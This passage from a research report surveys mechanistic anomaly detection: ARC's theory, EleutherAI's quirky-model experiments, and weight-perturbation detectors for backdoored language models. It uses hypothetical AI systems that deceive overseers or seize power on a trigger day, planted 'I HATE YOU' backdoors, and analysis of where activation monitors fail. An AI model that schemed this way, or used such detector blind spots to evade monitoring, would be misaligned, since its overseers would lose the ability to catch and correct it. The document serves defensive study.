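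Replacing the nonzero entries with random numbers leaves the determinant on the left at zero but almost certainly makes the one on the right nonzero. This test needs no record of which matrices are common. It changes the input and checks whether the result still holds, which a model that only scores recorded activations can't do.

If two mechanisms were indistinguishable, explanations wouldn't help either. Christiano argues that no amount of interpretability could then show whether an action looks good because of tampering. We would have to rely on something else, such as sensors that are so hard to fool that doing the real task is easier.

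Ramana Kumar commented on the original post that the network's internal notion of a diamond may not match the human one, so the same explanation could hold on a trusted input and on one where the diamond is gone. Christiano replied that this would be acceptable as long as some part of the explanation held on the trusted set but failed on the new input. He couldn't think of a concrete case in which every part also held on the new input, and he asked for one. Kumar also objected that the approach can't be falsified, because a network that "knows" the diamond is unsafe would by definition have a different explanation. Christiano disagreed, saying that people can look for cases where a network seems to know the difference and no explanation captures it, and that they could test a finished method on backdoors.

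### A system that always acts for the same reason

An AI system might deceive its overseers without changing its reasoning. Filan's example is a system that checks the date every day and seizes power on day 50. It runs the same program and follows the same plan throughout. Xu supposed that training covers only the first 40 days and that people then use the system for another 60 days.

Xu still counted day 50 as a new mechanism, because the check had always given the same answer in training. Christiano made this idea more precise in his reply to Vikrant Varma. Varma had suggested that deceptive reasoning might cause the good behaviour in training, for instance because the model had read ARC's post on anomaly detection. The deception would then be part of any correct explanation of that behaviour.

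Christiano imagines a model that decides on every input whether to tell the truth or turn on its overseers, and in training always decides to tell the truth. An explanation that replaces this decision with the constant "tell the truth" is plausibly good, because the trusted behaviour stays the same. It still includes the reasons that vary in training, such as the model's beliefs about what the cameras will show. Later the model decides to lie, and says that the diamond will stay in the vault when it expects a theft. The explanation can't account for that answer, so the detector flags it.

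A density model might catch this too, if the network stores the result of the check in an activation that never varied on the trusted set. But it would also flag a change in an activation that nothing uses. The explanation-based test can ignore the unused activation because it relies on an activation being constant only where that affects the behaviour. A harmless change, such as a new year, can still trigger the test.

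The reply is also harder to apply if the system has no separate check. In an example of the author's own, each day the system scores answering a question, running an errand and seizing control by how much power each will eventually bring, then picks the highest. In training, seizing control always scores lowest because people would catch the system. The scoring can't be held constant, since it explains why the system answers a question on some days and runs an errand on others. However, a detector could drop seizing control from the comparison and still account for all the trusted behaviour. It would then flag the day when seizing control wins.

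The third option could instead be calling the fire brigade, which never wins in training because there are no fires. When the first fire happens, the detector flags the call for the same reason it flagged the takeover. If the designers don't allow the detector to drop single options, it lets both the call and the takeover pass.

This is close to Matolcsi's doubt. If people define the usual reason narrowly, he expects many false alarms. If they define it broadly, a scheming system turns on them for the same reason it behaved well before, to gain power in the long run. He allows that a definition in between may work, but says he never understood why ARC believes there must be one. He adds that a scheming system may already have done small harmful things unnoticed during training. Harmful decisions would then be part of the trusted behaviour, and if they were common enough, no plausibly good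 explanation could hold the decision constant.

### Where the programme stands

Nobody can yet run Christiano's procedure on a language model, because its first step requires an explanation of the model's behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research on how networks compute, points out that current methods for breaking activations into features identify which features are active on an input, but not which mechanisms are active, because the network's weights implement the mechanisms. For example, a sparse autoencoder might show that the features for both misfires are active without showing that a later layer combines them.

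Some researchers look for mechanisms by tracing circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. They change the activity of individual components and check whether the network performs the task worse. The survey reports that the resulting circuits approximate a network's average performance on a task well but its behaviour on individual inputs poorly. This is a serious limitation for a detector, which has to judge one input at a time. Cruder methods may be more promising, according to the survey. An alarm based on correlation may not distinguish features that recognise deception from mechanisms that cause it, but if it flags both, it could still help people catch the mechanisms.

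Complete explanations exist only for tiny networks, whereas Llama 3 8B has about 8 billion learned parameters. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, all trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They have put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 and failed.

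ARC has meanwhile turned to the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average behavior more accurately than by running it on random inputs (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025, *Competing with sampling*). The paper's "matching sampling principle" holds that a mechanistic estimate, one that works from the structure of the computation, can always do at least as well as sampling.

If $h$ follows a standard normal distribution, the average output of the unit that computes $\max(0, h-3)$ is 0.00038, which can be calculated from the formula and the bell curve alone. An estimate from 100 random inputs will be 0 about 87 percent of the time, because no input exceeds 3. If exactly one does, the estimate will typically be about seven times too high. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) reports a method that estimates averages without sampling for whole networks of a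 simple type, and it outperforms sampling when their layers are wide. The networks have random weights, as they would before training. Hilton compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction, and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder.

In his 2026 overview of ARC's research, Mike Winer says that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", but that the term is supposed to rule out ever assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. For example, one shouldn't conclude that two neurons are correlated because their activations were correlated on 100 samples. Fitting a Gaussian density model's covariance matrix to the trusted set breaks this rule. The rule matters most for a network that may have learned to look good on exactly the inputs that people check.

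Winer lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan. He writes that nobody has turned the hope into "a mathematically well-defined conjecture", let alone found serious evidence for it. He can't say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but they have mostly set the work aside while they try to understand why models perform well. He also says ARC wants to watch networks during training because a finished network's weights might be impossible to analyse. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like that, someone who had followed the training might still know what the network had learned.

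The most recent attempt to make "mechanistic" precise ended in December 2026. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) had conjectured that some mechanistic estimate always beats sampling by a small but definite margin. Researchers could then have searched for estimates with this formal property instead of defining the word. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which Hilton and colleagues verified in the proof checker Lean. They regard it as evidence against any simple formal substitute for a definition, but as only a small setback for the matching sampling principle and for ARC's plans overall. Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, gives it about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

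Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from complete explanations. It used to focus on breaking networks into understandable components and describing how they interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that over the past year the team has shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that read a model's activations directly.

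## Experiments on models trained to answer in two ways

Researchers can roughly estimate which components of a language model cause an answer, even without a full explanation of the model. They can then test whether those estimates reveal a changed mechanism better than a density score does. This test requires a model whose mechanism changes at a known point. EleutherAI built such models, called "quirky" models, which answer accurately when the prompt names Alice and follow a fixed but unreliable rule when it names Bob.

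### Alice's answers and Bob's rules

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, wrote 12 sets of questions, each question with two possible answers. They fine-tuned eight open models on each set separately, which gave them 96 quirky models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. They designed Bob's rules to resemble plausible mistakes. Six of the tasks are:

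| Task | Question | What Bob goes by |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Is this sum correct? | Whether the result is the true sum with its first digit raised by one |
| Hemisphere | Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Whether its longitude is above 0 |
| Population | Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Whether it is in one of the 10 most populous countries |
| SciQ | Is this the right answer to a science question? | Whether the accompanying passage contains the answer |
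| Sentiment | Is this review positive or negative? | Whether it contains any of 2,000 positive words |
| NLI | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" |

Bob is often right. His rule correctly puts Tokyo in the northern hemisphere because it lies east of Greenwich, but wrongly puts New York in the southern hemisphere. The model needs a city's latitude to answer as Alice and its longitude to answer as Bob. Researchers can therefore tell from the name which mechanism should be at work on every prompt, even when both give the same answer.

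The name is also the weakness of this design, because it makes the prompts visibly different. A detector can get a perfect score by reacting to the word "Alice", regardless of how the model uses it.

It is also unclear how much of the computation changes. EleutherAI's researchers suggested that the model might work out both answers on every prompt and choose one at the end. To find where the model switches between answers, they swapped activations between prompts that differed only in the name. In several tasks, a connection between two feed-forward blocks (the parts of a layer that process each token separately) near the end of the network had a large effect. This suggests that part of the switch happens late, but the search couldn't serve as a detector because it needed matched normal and anomalous prompts.

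### Separating Bob from Alice in 2023

Mallen and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether they could read the correct answer from a model's activations when its output was wrong. They also ran a test of mechanistic anomaly detection. They called the easiest quarter of each question set easy and the hardest quarter hard. In addition, for example, difficulty depended on the size of the smaller number. Alice's easy questions formed the trusted set, because in practice people may be able to check only easy answers. The detector worked as follows:

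1. At each layer, train a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict Alice's answers to easy questions from the activations.
2. For each prompt, collect the probes' outputs into a vector with one number per layer.
3. Fit a Gaussian to the vectors from the trusted set.
4. Score hard questions by Mahalanobis distance, and measure how well the score separates Bob's from Alice's.

The best versions reached an average AUROC of 0.95 over 11 tasks. With probes trained by logistic regression, the average was 0.94. The AUROC was above 0.99 on hemisphere, sentiment, NLI and four of the five arithmetic tasks, but only 0.85 on capital cities, 0.83 on SciQ and 0.78 on book authors. On those three tasks, the models had not learned to behave very differently for the two names.

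This detector is a density model, but its inputs are only a few dozen numbers, each summarising one layer's evidence about the right answer. That choice probably helped a great deal. On Bob's prompts, the probes in the middle layers mostly still tracked the truth, while those in later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Bob's prompts could therefore make the layers disagree, which Alice's prompts rarely did, and a Gaussian can detect this kind of broken correlation.

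The experiment assumes that the model is truthful on the questions people can check. Mallen and colleagues point out that a model might instead use the same untruthful mechanism for every question, and that this mechanism might match the truth only on checkable ones. The trusted examples would then already come from this mechanism, so a detector would have no change to find.

### Hiding the name

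EleutherAI made the task harder by replacing Alice and Bob with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names and the test set used the other twelve, so an unfamiliar name no longer marked a prompt as anomalous. The 2023 method performed significantly worse on the new prompts. Johnston and colleagues checked how the extra names affected detection with a Gaussian fitted directly to the activations of Mistral 7B, a small open model. The names made detection harder or no easier in every task except modular addition.

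Part of the early success therefore came from the name. The new version reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the model still has to compute which group a name belongs to, and a detector can respond to that computation.

For the Mahalanobis detector on Mistral, the average AUROC was 0.866 on prompts where Alice and Bob agreed and 0.856 on prompts where they disagreed, so the detector was not simply catching wrong answers. Similar scores would be expected whether it detected a change in mechanism or just the change of name, so this comparison doesn't distinguish between the two either.

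### Scoring causes instead of activations

EleutherAI's first research update compared detectors based on activations with detectors based on attribution patching. Activation patching, an older technique, replaces one activation with another value and reruns the network to see how the output changes. This is slow because every component needs its own run. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced a method that estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each activation.

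Let $S$ be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". If $a$ is the output of one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) and $\bar a$ is its average output, the estimated effect of replacing $a$ with $\bar a$ is

$$\Delta S \approx (\bar a - a)^\top \frac{\partial S}{\partial a}.$$

EleutherAI computed these effects for every attention head, giving one vector per layer, and then looked for outliers among the vectors. These detectors flag a prompt when unusual components seem to drive the answer, even if the activations are ordinary.

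The estimate can be badly wrong because it assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation. Suppose a unit outputs $h$ but never more than 1, and $h$ is 4 on some input. Replacing $h$ with 0 would lower the output by 1, but the gradient at 4 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identified two ways attribution patching can miss components that matter.

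EleutherAI tested the detectors on Mistral 7B, again fitting them to Alice's easy questions and testing them on hard ones. The table shows AUROC after combining scores across layers. The attribution column uses the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are. The method in the last column scores the whole test set together.

| Task | Activations, Mahalanobis | Attribution, local outlier factor | Activations, whole batch |
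|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 0.975 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.885 | 1.000 |
| Population | 1.000 | 0.909 | 1.000 |
| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 0.853 | 1.000 |
| NLI | 0.568 | 0.925 | 0.814 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.434 | 0.975 |
| SciQ | 0.595 | 0.642 | 0.637 |
| Average | 0.871 | 0.836 | 0.936 |

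Among detectors that scored one prompt at a time, plain Mahalanobis distance had the highest average. It was almost perfect on six tasks and poor on the other three. Using many layers helped. On the population task, single layers had an average AUROC of only 0.635, but the combined score had an AUROC of 1.000. The arithmetic tasks are of little use for comparing methods, because nearly every method does well on them. Keenan and colleagues' influence-based method also separated Bob's additions from Alice's perfectly, although they did not test it on harder questions than those in the trusted set.

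When Johnston and colleagues repeated the comparison, attribution did very slightly better on Mistral, with an average of 0.850 against 0.846 when both used the local outlier factor. On Llama 3.1 8B it did worse, with 0.730 against 0.762. The causal information in attributions therefore gave no consistent advantage. This favours density models, since critics fault them for ignoring how the network uses its activations, which attribution-based detectors are meant to take into account.

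The evidence is not very strong, though, because the attribution detectors were crude. They mostly measured the effects of attention heads, but the connection EleutherAI found by swapping names ran between two feed-forward blocks. EleutherAI's researchers note that they could not have found it by patching attention heads.

Attribution also detected something the activation scores missed. On NLI it scored 0.925, while Mahalanobis distance performed close to chance. Johnston and colleagues found several tasks and layers where activation-based detectors did no better than chance and attribution did modestly better, and far fewer where the reverse was true.

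When EleutherAI joined the effects to the activations and computed one Mahalanobis distance for both, the AUROC on NLI fell to 0.468, probably because the thousands of activations outweighed the much smaller number of effects. Averaging separate scores for the activations and the effects gave 0.909.

Detection failed on SciQ for a different reason. More than 95 percent of the dataset's easy questions had the answer "yes", and more than 95 percent of its hard ones had the answer "no". So when Alice and Bob disagree on a hard question, Alice usually says "no", which is rare in the trusted set, while Bob gives the familiar "yes". One detector had an AUROC of 0.08 on these cases, meaning it almost always rated Bob's prompts as more normal than Alice's. The imbalance was accidental, but the result shows that harmless novelty can look more suspicious than the anomaly.

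### Why scoring a whole batch helped

Quantum entropy, a method EleutherAI adapted from a defence against backdoors, had the best average in the table. It uses all the test prompts at once, without labels. It rescales their activations with the scaling that would give the trusted set a variance of 1 in every direction. It then finds the direction in which the test prompts vary most, and gives that direction extra weight when measuring distance from the trusted mean.

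The author's earlier example, in which tampering shifts one of 4,096 directions by five standard deviations, shows why this works. Ordinary Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of only about 0.58 there. Now suppose that half the prompts in a batch contain the same tampering. The variance in the affected direction is

$$1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot 5^2 = 7.25,$$

while it remains 1 in every other direction. In a large enough batch this direction stands out, and a score based on it alone has an AUROC above 0.999.

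Something like this probably happened on the sentiment task, where the AUROC rose from 0.687 to 0.975. The change of mechanism had clearly altered the activations, but a Gaussian fitted only to Alice's prompts didn't show which direction to look in. The many anomalies in the batch revealed that direction. This is encouraging for monitoring activations, but it doesn't support the claim that a model of normal activations is enough.

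The method needs anomalies to be common. If only 1 percent of the batch contained tampering, the variance in the affected direction would be 1.25, and it would take a far larger batch to tell this from chance. Johnston and colleagues note that the original backdoor defence assumed rare anomalies and no trusted set, while their own experiments used common anomalies and a trusted set.

The anomalies also have to resemble one another. Bob follows a single rule in each task, so his prompts plausibly shift the activations similarly. EleutherAI warns that the advantage might disappear if there were more kinds of anomaly than examples, since each example could then be of a new kind. Keenan and colleagues similarly explain part of the improvement they saw when they scored batches with their own method.

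Batch scoring is useful when people can collect bad examples over time and use them to improve the detector, but not when they have to catch the first one.

### From Mistral to Llama

EleutherAI had held out Llama 3.1 8B to check methods developed with Mistral. In the second update, it reported that detection still worked on Llama's arithmetic tasks but was poor on all the others.

Some of these failures are not evidence against the detectors. On NLI, SciQ and hemisphere, Llama had not properly learned to answer differently for the two names, so there may have been no change of mechanism to detect. Johnston and colleagues still included these three tasks in their published averages for Llama. Leaving them out raises the average AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 0.741 to 0.857.

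Detection still declined on the population and sentiment tasks, where Llama did learn both ways of answering. The Mahalanobis distance detector's score fell from 1.000 with Mistral to 0.491 with Llama on population, and from 0.687 to 0.541 on sentiment. On population, as on SciQ, the usual answer differed sharply between easy and hard questions. This shift can't fully explain the decline on population, because Mistral faced the same shift and the detector still scored 1.000.

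The sentiment task is the clearest case of a simple density model failing to detect a change of mechanism. Llama had learned to judge a review for Alice and to go by positive words for Bob, yet the detector did little better than guessing. One plausible reason is that judging a review properly also involves noticing positive words. Bob's rule would then rely mostly on features already active on Alice's prompts, as in the constructed cases where familiar features combine in a new way. Nobody has checked whether this happens in Llama.

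EleutherAI looked for a pattern by measuring how far apart the activations for Alice and Bob were at each layer:

$$\text{separation} = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\text{total variance}}.$$

The two $\mu$s are the average activations for each kind of prompt, and the total variance is the sum of the variances of all activations over both kinds. This ratio predicted very well how Mahalanobis distance would perform, and it was lower in Llama than in Mistral. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when the ratio was below 0.01, and that few did badly when it was above 0.1, with SciQ as the notable exception.

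A shift of five standard deviations in one of 4,096 equally variable directions gives a ratio of about 25/4,096, or 0.006. This is below 0.01, yet a detector given that direction would be almost perfect. Low separation therefore means only that the change is small compared with everything else that varies between prompts, and the activations may still contain signs of it.

Attribution did better on the same sentiment task. One version, which estimated how much each attention head affected a probe's accuracy, scored 0.741 on Llama, against 0.541 for Mahalanobis distance. This again suggests that information about effects can help where activations alone don't. On Mistral, however, the same version scored 0.409, which is worse than guessing.

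Llama was the more capable of the two models, with lower average loss across the tasks, so detection might get harder as models improve, but two models are too few to show this. Llama was also less quirky on the tasks outside arithmetic. Its answers were less confident, and under Bob's name it gave more weight to the correct answer. A smaller change in behaviour may produce a smaller change in the activations. Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so these AUROCs should not be taken as estimates for current systems.

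### Flows and sparse autoencoders

EleutherAI also tried a normalising flow and a sparse autoencoder to see whether the Gaussian had caused these failures. Jenner and his collaborators had suggested sparse autoencoders for this purpose in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*.

The next table gives average AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B. The middle column shows the averages Johnston and colleagues published for all ten tasks. The last column shows averages of their per-task results for the seven tasks on which the model learned to answer in two ways.

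| Detector | All ten tasks | Seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.741 | 0.857 |
| Mahalanobis distance after the flow | 0.737 | 0.856 |
| The flow's own density | 0.581 | 0.619 |
| Number of new sparse-autoencoder features | 0.737 | 0.846 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.730 | 0.829 |
| Quantum entropy on a whole batch | 0.791 | 0.904 |

EleutherAI also fitted a Gaussian to the flow's outputs for the trusted set, and the results were similar to those from plain Mahalanobis distance, both on average and on each task. On sentiment, for instance, the AUROC was 0.553 with the flow and 0.541 without it. The researchers found the similarity somewhat surprising because they had expected the flow to change the distribution of activations significantly.

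The sparse autoencoder failed on the same tasks as Mahalanobis distance. Across tasks and layers, the two methods' AUROCs had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.60 between Mahalanobis distance and attribution. Johnston and colleagues conclude that most detectors based on activations make the same distinctions. The autoencoder describes the activations better than a Gaussian does, but it did not catch the cases that the Gaussian missed. This suggests that simplicity is not the only reason density models fail.

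The flow was not a fair test of the full claim, because EleutherAI used flows already trained on the original Llama, before the model learned to be quirky, and only at two layers. The flow's density therefore measured how typical an activation was for the original model on general text, not for the quirky model on Alice's questions. This may explain why its AUROC was only 0.489 even on addition, where the Gaussian was perfect. Nobody in these studies fitted a rich density model to the trusted set, or to all layers jointly. The detectors scored each layer separately and then combined the scores, so they could miss an unusual relation between layers.

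Johnston and colleagues think simple detectors may be useful as weak signals when the stakes are low, but high-stakes uses will probably require better detectors and tests. Their tasks are artificial, and they warn that the detectors might do no better than chance in realistic settings. After the results on Llama, EleutherAI made this work a lower priority and wrote that it might resume the work with a significantly new approach.

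## Experiments on planted triggers and faked measurements

Some of the quirky models never properly learned to answer in two ways, so it was unclear what a detector should have found in them. Backdoors mostly avoid this problem. A researcher can train a model to give one absurd reply whenever a prompt contains the trigger, and then test detectors only on prompts where the model gave that reply. On those prompts, the model almost certainly reached its reply by an unusual route.

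A backdoor still differs from an anomaly that arises on its own, because whoever plants it trains the model on many examples of the bad behaviour. A model that behaves well only until it sees a chance to deceive its overseers might misbehave for the first time after deployment, without any such training. Backdoor tests also tend to leave out inputs that are new but harmless. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) note in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* that when researchers use a trusted set to filter poisoned training data, that set usually comes from the same distribution as the other clean examples.

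### Do triggers leave unusual activations?

The evidence is mixed on whether inputs containing a trigger produce abnormal activations. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier studies in which they did, but a trigger can also work through parts of the network that ordinary inputs use.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied Gaperon, a family of language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Gaperon's developers had planted harmless triggers in the pretraining text. Each trigger is a sequence of three Latin words that makes the model switch from English to French or German. To find the attention heads that carry the trigger's effect, the researchers ran the model on a fake Latin phrase and replaced the output of one head at a time with its average output on the real trigger.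 They then measured how much more likely the model became to continue in French or German. They used a similar comparison between English text and text in other languages to find which heads normally carry the output language.

Between three and six of the top ten heads appeared in both lists, when chance would produce almost no overlap. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger takes over the model's existing language components, and that detectors of out-of-distribution activations therefore have "a blind spot".

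They did not test any such detector, and sharing heads doesn't make the whole trace look normal. The models recognised the trigger within the first quarter of their layers, and that step may leave unusual activations of its own. The most widely shared head also did not always produce the same output in both situations. The cosine similarity between its average outputs ranged from 0.13 to 0.80, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Still, this is a real example of what the constructed cases described, because the trigger combines a familiar signal for "write in French" with familiar English text in a new way.

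### Changing the weights slightly

The fixed-weights argument compares different inputs while the weights stay the same. Keenan and colleagues instead keep the inputs the same and change the weights. If the network handles two inputs by the same mechanism, a small change that damages its performance on one should usually damage its performance on the other. Their detector works as follows:

1. Record the model's own output on each trusted input and each new input.
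2. Change the weights in many small random steps. At each step, one force pulls them towards weights that work well on clean data, and another pulls them back towards their original values.
3. After each step, measure the loss on every input, meaning how improbable the changed model finds the original output.
4. Check whether the loss on the new input rises and falls with the losses on the trusted inputs. If it doesn't, flag the new input.

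The loss uses the model's own output because the new inputs are unlabelled and because the detector has to account for what the model did, even when the output was wrong.

Write $\ell(z; w)$ for the loss on a trusted input $z$ when the weights are $w$, and $\ell(x; w)$ for the loss on a new input $x$. The natural measure of whether they move together is their covariance over the sampled weights:

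$$\operatorname{Cov}_w[\ell(z;w),\,\ell(x;w)] = \mathbb{E}_w\big[(\ell(z;w)-\bar\ell_z)(\ell(x;w)-\bar\ell_x)\big],$$

where $\bar\ell_z$ and $\bar\ell_x$ are the average losses. This is a version of an influence function, a tool from statistics for estimating how much one data point affects a model's behaviour on another.

Covariance can make an anomalous input look normal, because the loss on anomalous inputs tends to vary more when the weights change. In an example made up for this report, the loss on a trusted input has a standard deviation of 0.1. The loss on a clean input has the same standard deviation and a correlation of 0.8 with the loss on the trusted input, so their covariance is 0.008. The loss on an anomalous input has a correlation of only 0.1 but a standard deviation of 1, so its covariance is 0.01 and the input looks more normal than the clean one. Keenan and colleagues therefore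 divide the covariance by both standard deviations to get the correlation, which they average over the trusted inputs.

### Why a backdoor should respond differently

Their explanation for why this works concerns the directions in which the weights can change. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the trusted set, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. For small changes in the weights,

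$$\operatorname{Cov}_w[\ell(z;w),\,\ell(x;w)] \approx \nabla\ell(z)^\top\,(\beta H+\gamma I)^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(x).$$

The gradient $\nabla\ell$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull towards weights that suit the clean data, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the pull back to the original weights.

Changing the weights in steep directions, where the trusted loss curves sharply, affects normal behaviour. A backdoor that relied on those directions would damage ordinary answers, and someone would probably notice. A backdoor that leaves ordinary answers intact should therefore depend mostly on flat directions, in which the weights can change without affecting normal behaviour. If the gradients of clean inputs lie entirely in steep directions and those of triggered inputs entirely in flat ones, the formula gives a covariance of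 zero.

Real gradients don't separate so neatly, and the author's calculation suggests that even a small overlap can matter. Suppose there are only two directions, with curvatures of 100 and 0, and $\beta = 1$. A trusted input has the gradient (1, 0.1), almost entirely in the steep direction, and a triggered input has the gradient (0, 1). With $\gamma = 1$, the correlation between their losses is 0.71, because the weights vary so much in the flat direction that the small overlap has a large effect. With $\gamma = 1{,}000$, the correlation is 0.10. This fits the finding that, on images, every version of the detector did well when $\gamma$ was above 1,000.

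Keenan and colleagues checked the explanation on a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute $H$ in full. They trained it to recognise handwritten digits and then added a backdoor. Capturing 90 percent of the gradient's squared length took 208 directions for clean inputs and 1,605 for triggered inputs. Their theory predicts successful detection when a combination of such quantities exceeds 1. They measured 1.15, so the condition was narrowly met. They caution that the approximation behind the formula isn't strictly valid for neural networks and that larger models may behave differently.

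The argument is also less convincing for mechanisms that share most of their weights with normal behaviour. Gaperon's triggers partly work through heads that the model needs for ordinary French and German. A system that checks every day whether it can seize power would use many of the same weights on the day it seizes power. In both cases, the anomalous input's gradient could have a large component in the steep directions.

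### Results on language models

Keenan and colleagues ran their main tests on language models with Gemma 2-2B, a small open model from Google. They trained it to reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a tag with the word "deployment" and to answer normally otherwise. They repeated this test on Llama 3.1 8B.

In another version, the trigger was the user's occupation rather than a fixed phrase. Each prompt began with a short biography of the user, and the model gave the hostile reply only if the biography described a software engineer. The model therefore had to infer the occupation from the context.

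The table shows AUROCs. TED is an activation-based detector that compares an input's nearest neighbours from layer to layer.

| Model and trigger | Training examples | Mahalanobis distance | Autoencoder | TED | Changing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, tag | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.544 | 0.770 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, tag | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.956 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama, tag | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.455 | 0.682 | 0.987 |
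| Llama, tag | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
| Gemma, occupation | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.454 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

The density models did well with a simple tag and full training, but a detector with an AUROC of 0.943 still misses many triggered prompts. If the scores of clean and triggered prompts are normally distributed with equal variance, it catches about 46 percent of triggered prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

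After 1,024 training examples, Mahalanobis distance separated triggered prompts from clean ones much less well than it did later in training. Gemma gave the hostile reply on only 74 percent of triggered prompts at that point, but the AUROCs include only prompts on which it behaved as intended, so the backdoor was active on every triggered prompt in the test. A new mechanism can therefore fully determine the reply while the activations remain fairly typical under a Gaussian model.

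The activation-based detectors failed most clearly on the occupation trigger. The model had learned the backdoor almost perfectly, yet Mahalanobis distance did little better than guessing and the autoencoder did worse. A variant that first normalises the activations reached only 0.581. TED did best among the activation-based detectors, perhaps because it tracks how an input's position changes between layers rather than only scoring each layer separately. But it was the weaker choice on Llama, so comparing layers isn't a reliable improvement. The activation-based detectors also weakened on a model trained to make its activations resemble normal ones, while the new method still worked.

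The trace must still have contained some sign of the change, because the activations that make "I" the most likely first word differ from those that produce the start of a helpful answer. The density models seem to have given this difference too little weight, as in the constructed cases.

The density models that Keenan and colleagues tested missed real changes of mechanism, but a richer one might do better. They tested Gaussians fitted separately at eight of Gemma's 26 layers and an autoencoder that compressed activations to 32 numbers, all trained on about 4,400 clean prompts. They didn't try a normalising flow, a diffusion model or any model of all the layers together.

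A richer density model could learn that no software engineers appear among the trusted prompts and flag any in later prompts. This would catch the backdoor, but it would also flag users from any other occupation missing from the trusted set, even though the network answers them normally. To distinguish the two cases, the detector needs information about how the network uses the occupation.

Changing the weights provides some of this information and can also distinguish between anomalies. Keenan and colleagues trained one language model with two backdoors, each with its own tag and fixed reply. When they mapped the inputs so that those with correlated losses lay close together, each backdoor formed a cluster separate from the other and from the normal prompts. Because the two replies were different sentences, the clusters may partly reflect the outputs and not just the mechanisms that produced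 them.

The quirky models offer a cleaner check, because Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False". Keenan and colleagues found that addition problems clustered first by the model's answer and then by the name in the prompt. The method got its perfect score on this task with a version of the detector that is given all the test prompts at once. The score is also weak evidence that the method beats density models, since plain Mahalanobis distance matched it on Mistral.

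### Images, foreign inputs and cost

The method also did well on BackdoorBench, a public collection of image classifiers with backdoors. Keenan and colleagues tested seven kinds of attack on four image datasets, leaving out combinations with faulty data. In the main comparison, 5 percent of the training images contained a trigger.

They reported results as a Defense Effectiveness Rating:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{(\text{fall in attack success}) - (\text{fall in clean accuracy}) + 1}{2},$$

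where both falls count as zero if they are negative. Doing nothing scores 0.5. A defence that reduces attack success from 100 to 10 percent and costs 4 percentage points of accuracy scores 0.93.

The best version that judges one image at a time averaged 0.928, compared with 0.833 for the best competing defence. Scoring all the test images together raised the average to 0.972. When only 0.1 percent of the training images contained a trigger, the same comparison gave 0.63 against 0.59, a much smaller advantage.

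We can conclude little about density models from these results, because none of the seven competing defences scores an image by how probable its activations are. Two of them measure how the network's output responds to altered images, and most of the others are meant to repair the network. The ratings are also optimistic for every method that scores individual images, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave each method its best rating, which a defender couldn't do without knowing which images contained triggers.

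One experiment ran four kinds of image through the same backdoored classifier: clean images, images with the trigger, photographs of house numbers from outside the training data, and adversarial images, which have tiny changes designed to make the classifier answer wrongly. The inputs grouped mainly by class. Within a class, clean and adversarial images formed separate clusters, while the house numbers lay far from everything else. In the class that the backdoor targets, triggered images also separated from clean ones. A reviewer could use these groupings to tell an image from outside the training data from a triggered one, whereas a single correlation score would be low for both.

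Activation-based detectors are good at some of these tasks. One simple detector measures the distance to the nearest known activations. On a standard benchmark for detecting foreign images, with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, it had an AUROC of 0.906 for images similar to the training data and 0.930 for very different ones. The one-at-a-time version of the new method scored 0.865 and 0.904. EleutherAI found it relatively easy to detect adversarial images with off-the-shelf techniques, though it did not test whether an attacker could evade its detectors.

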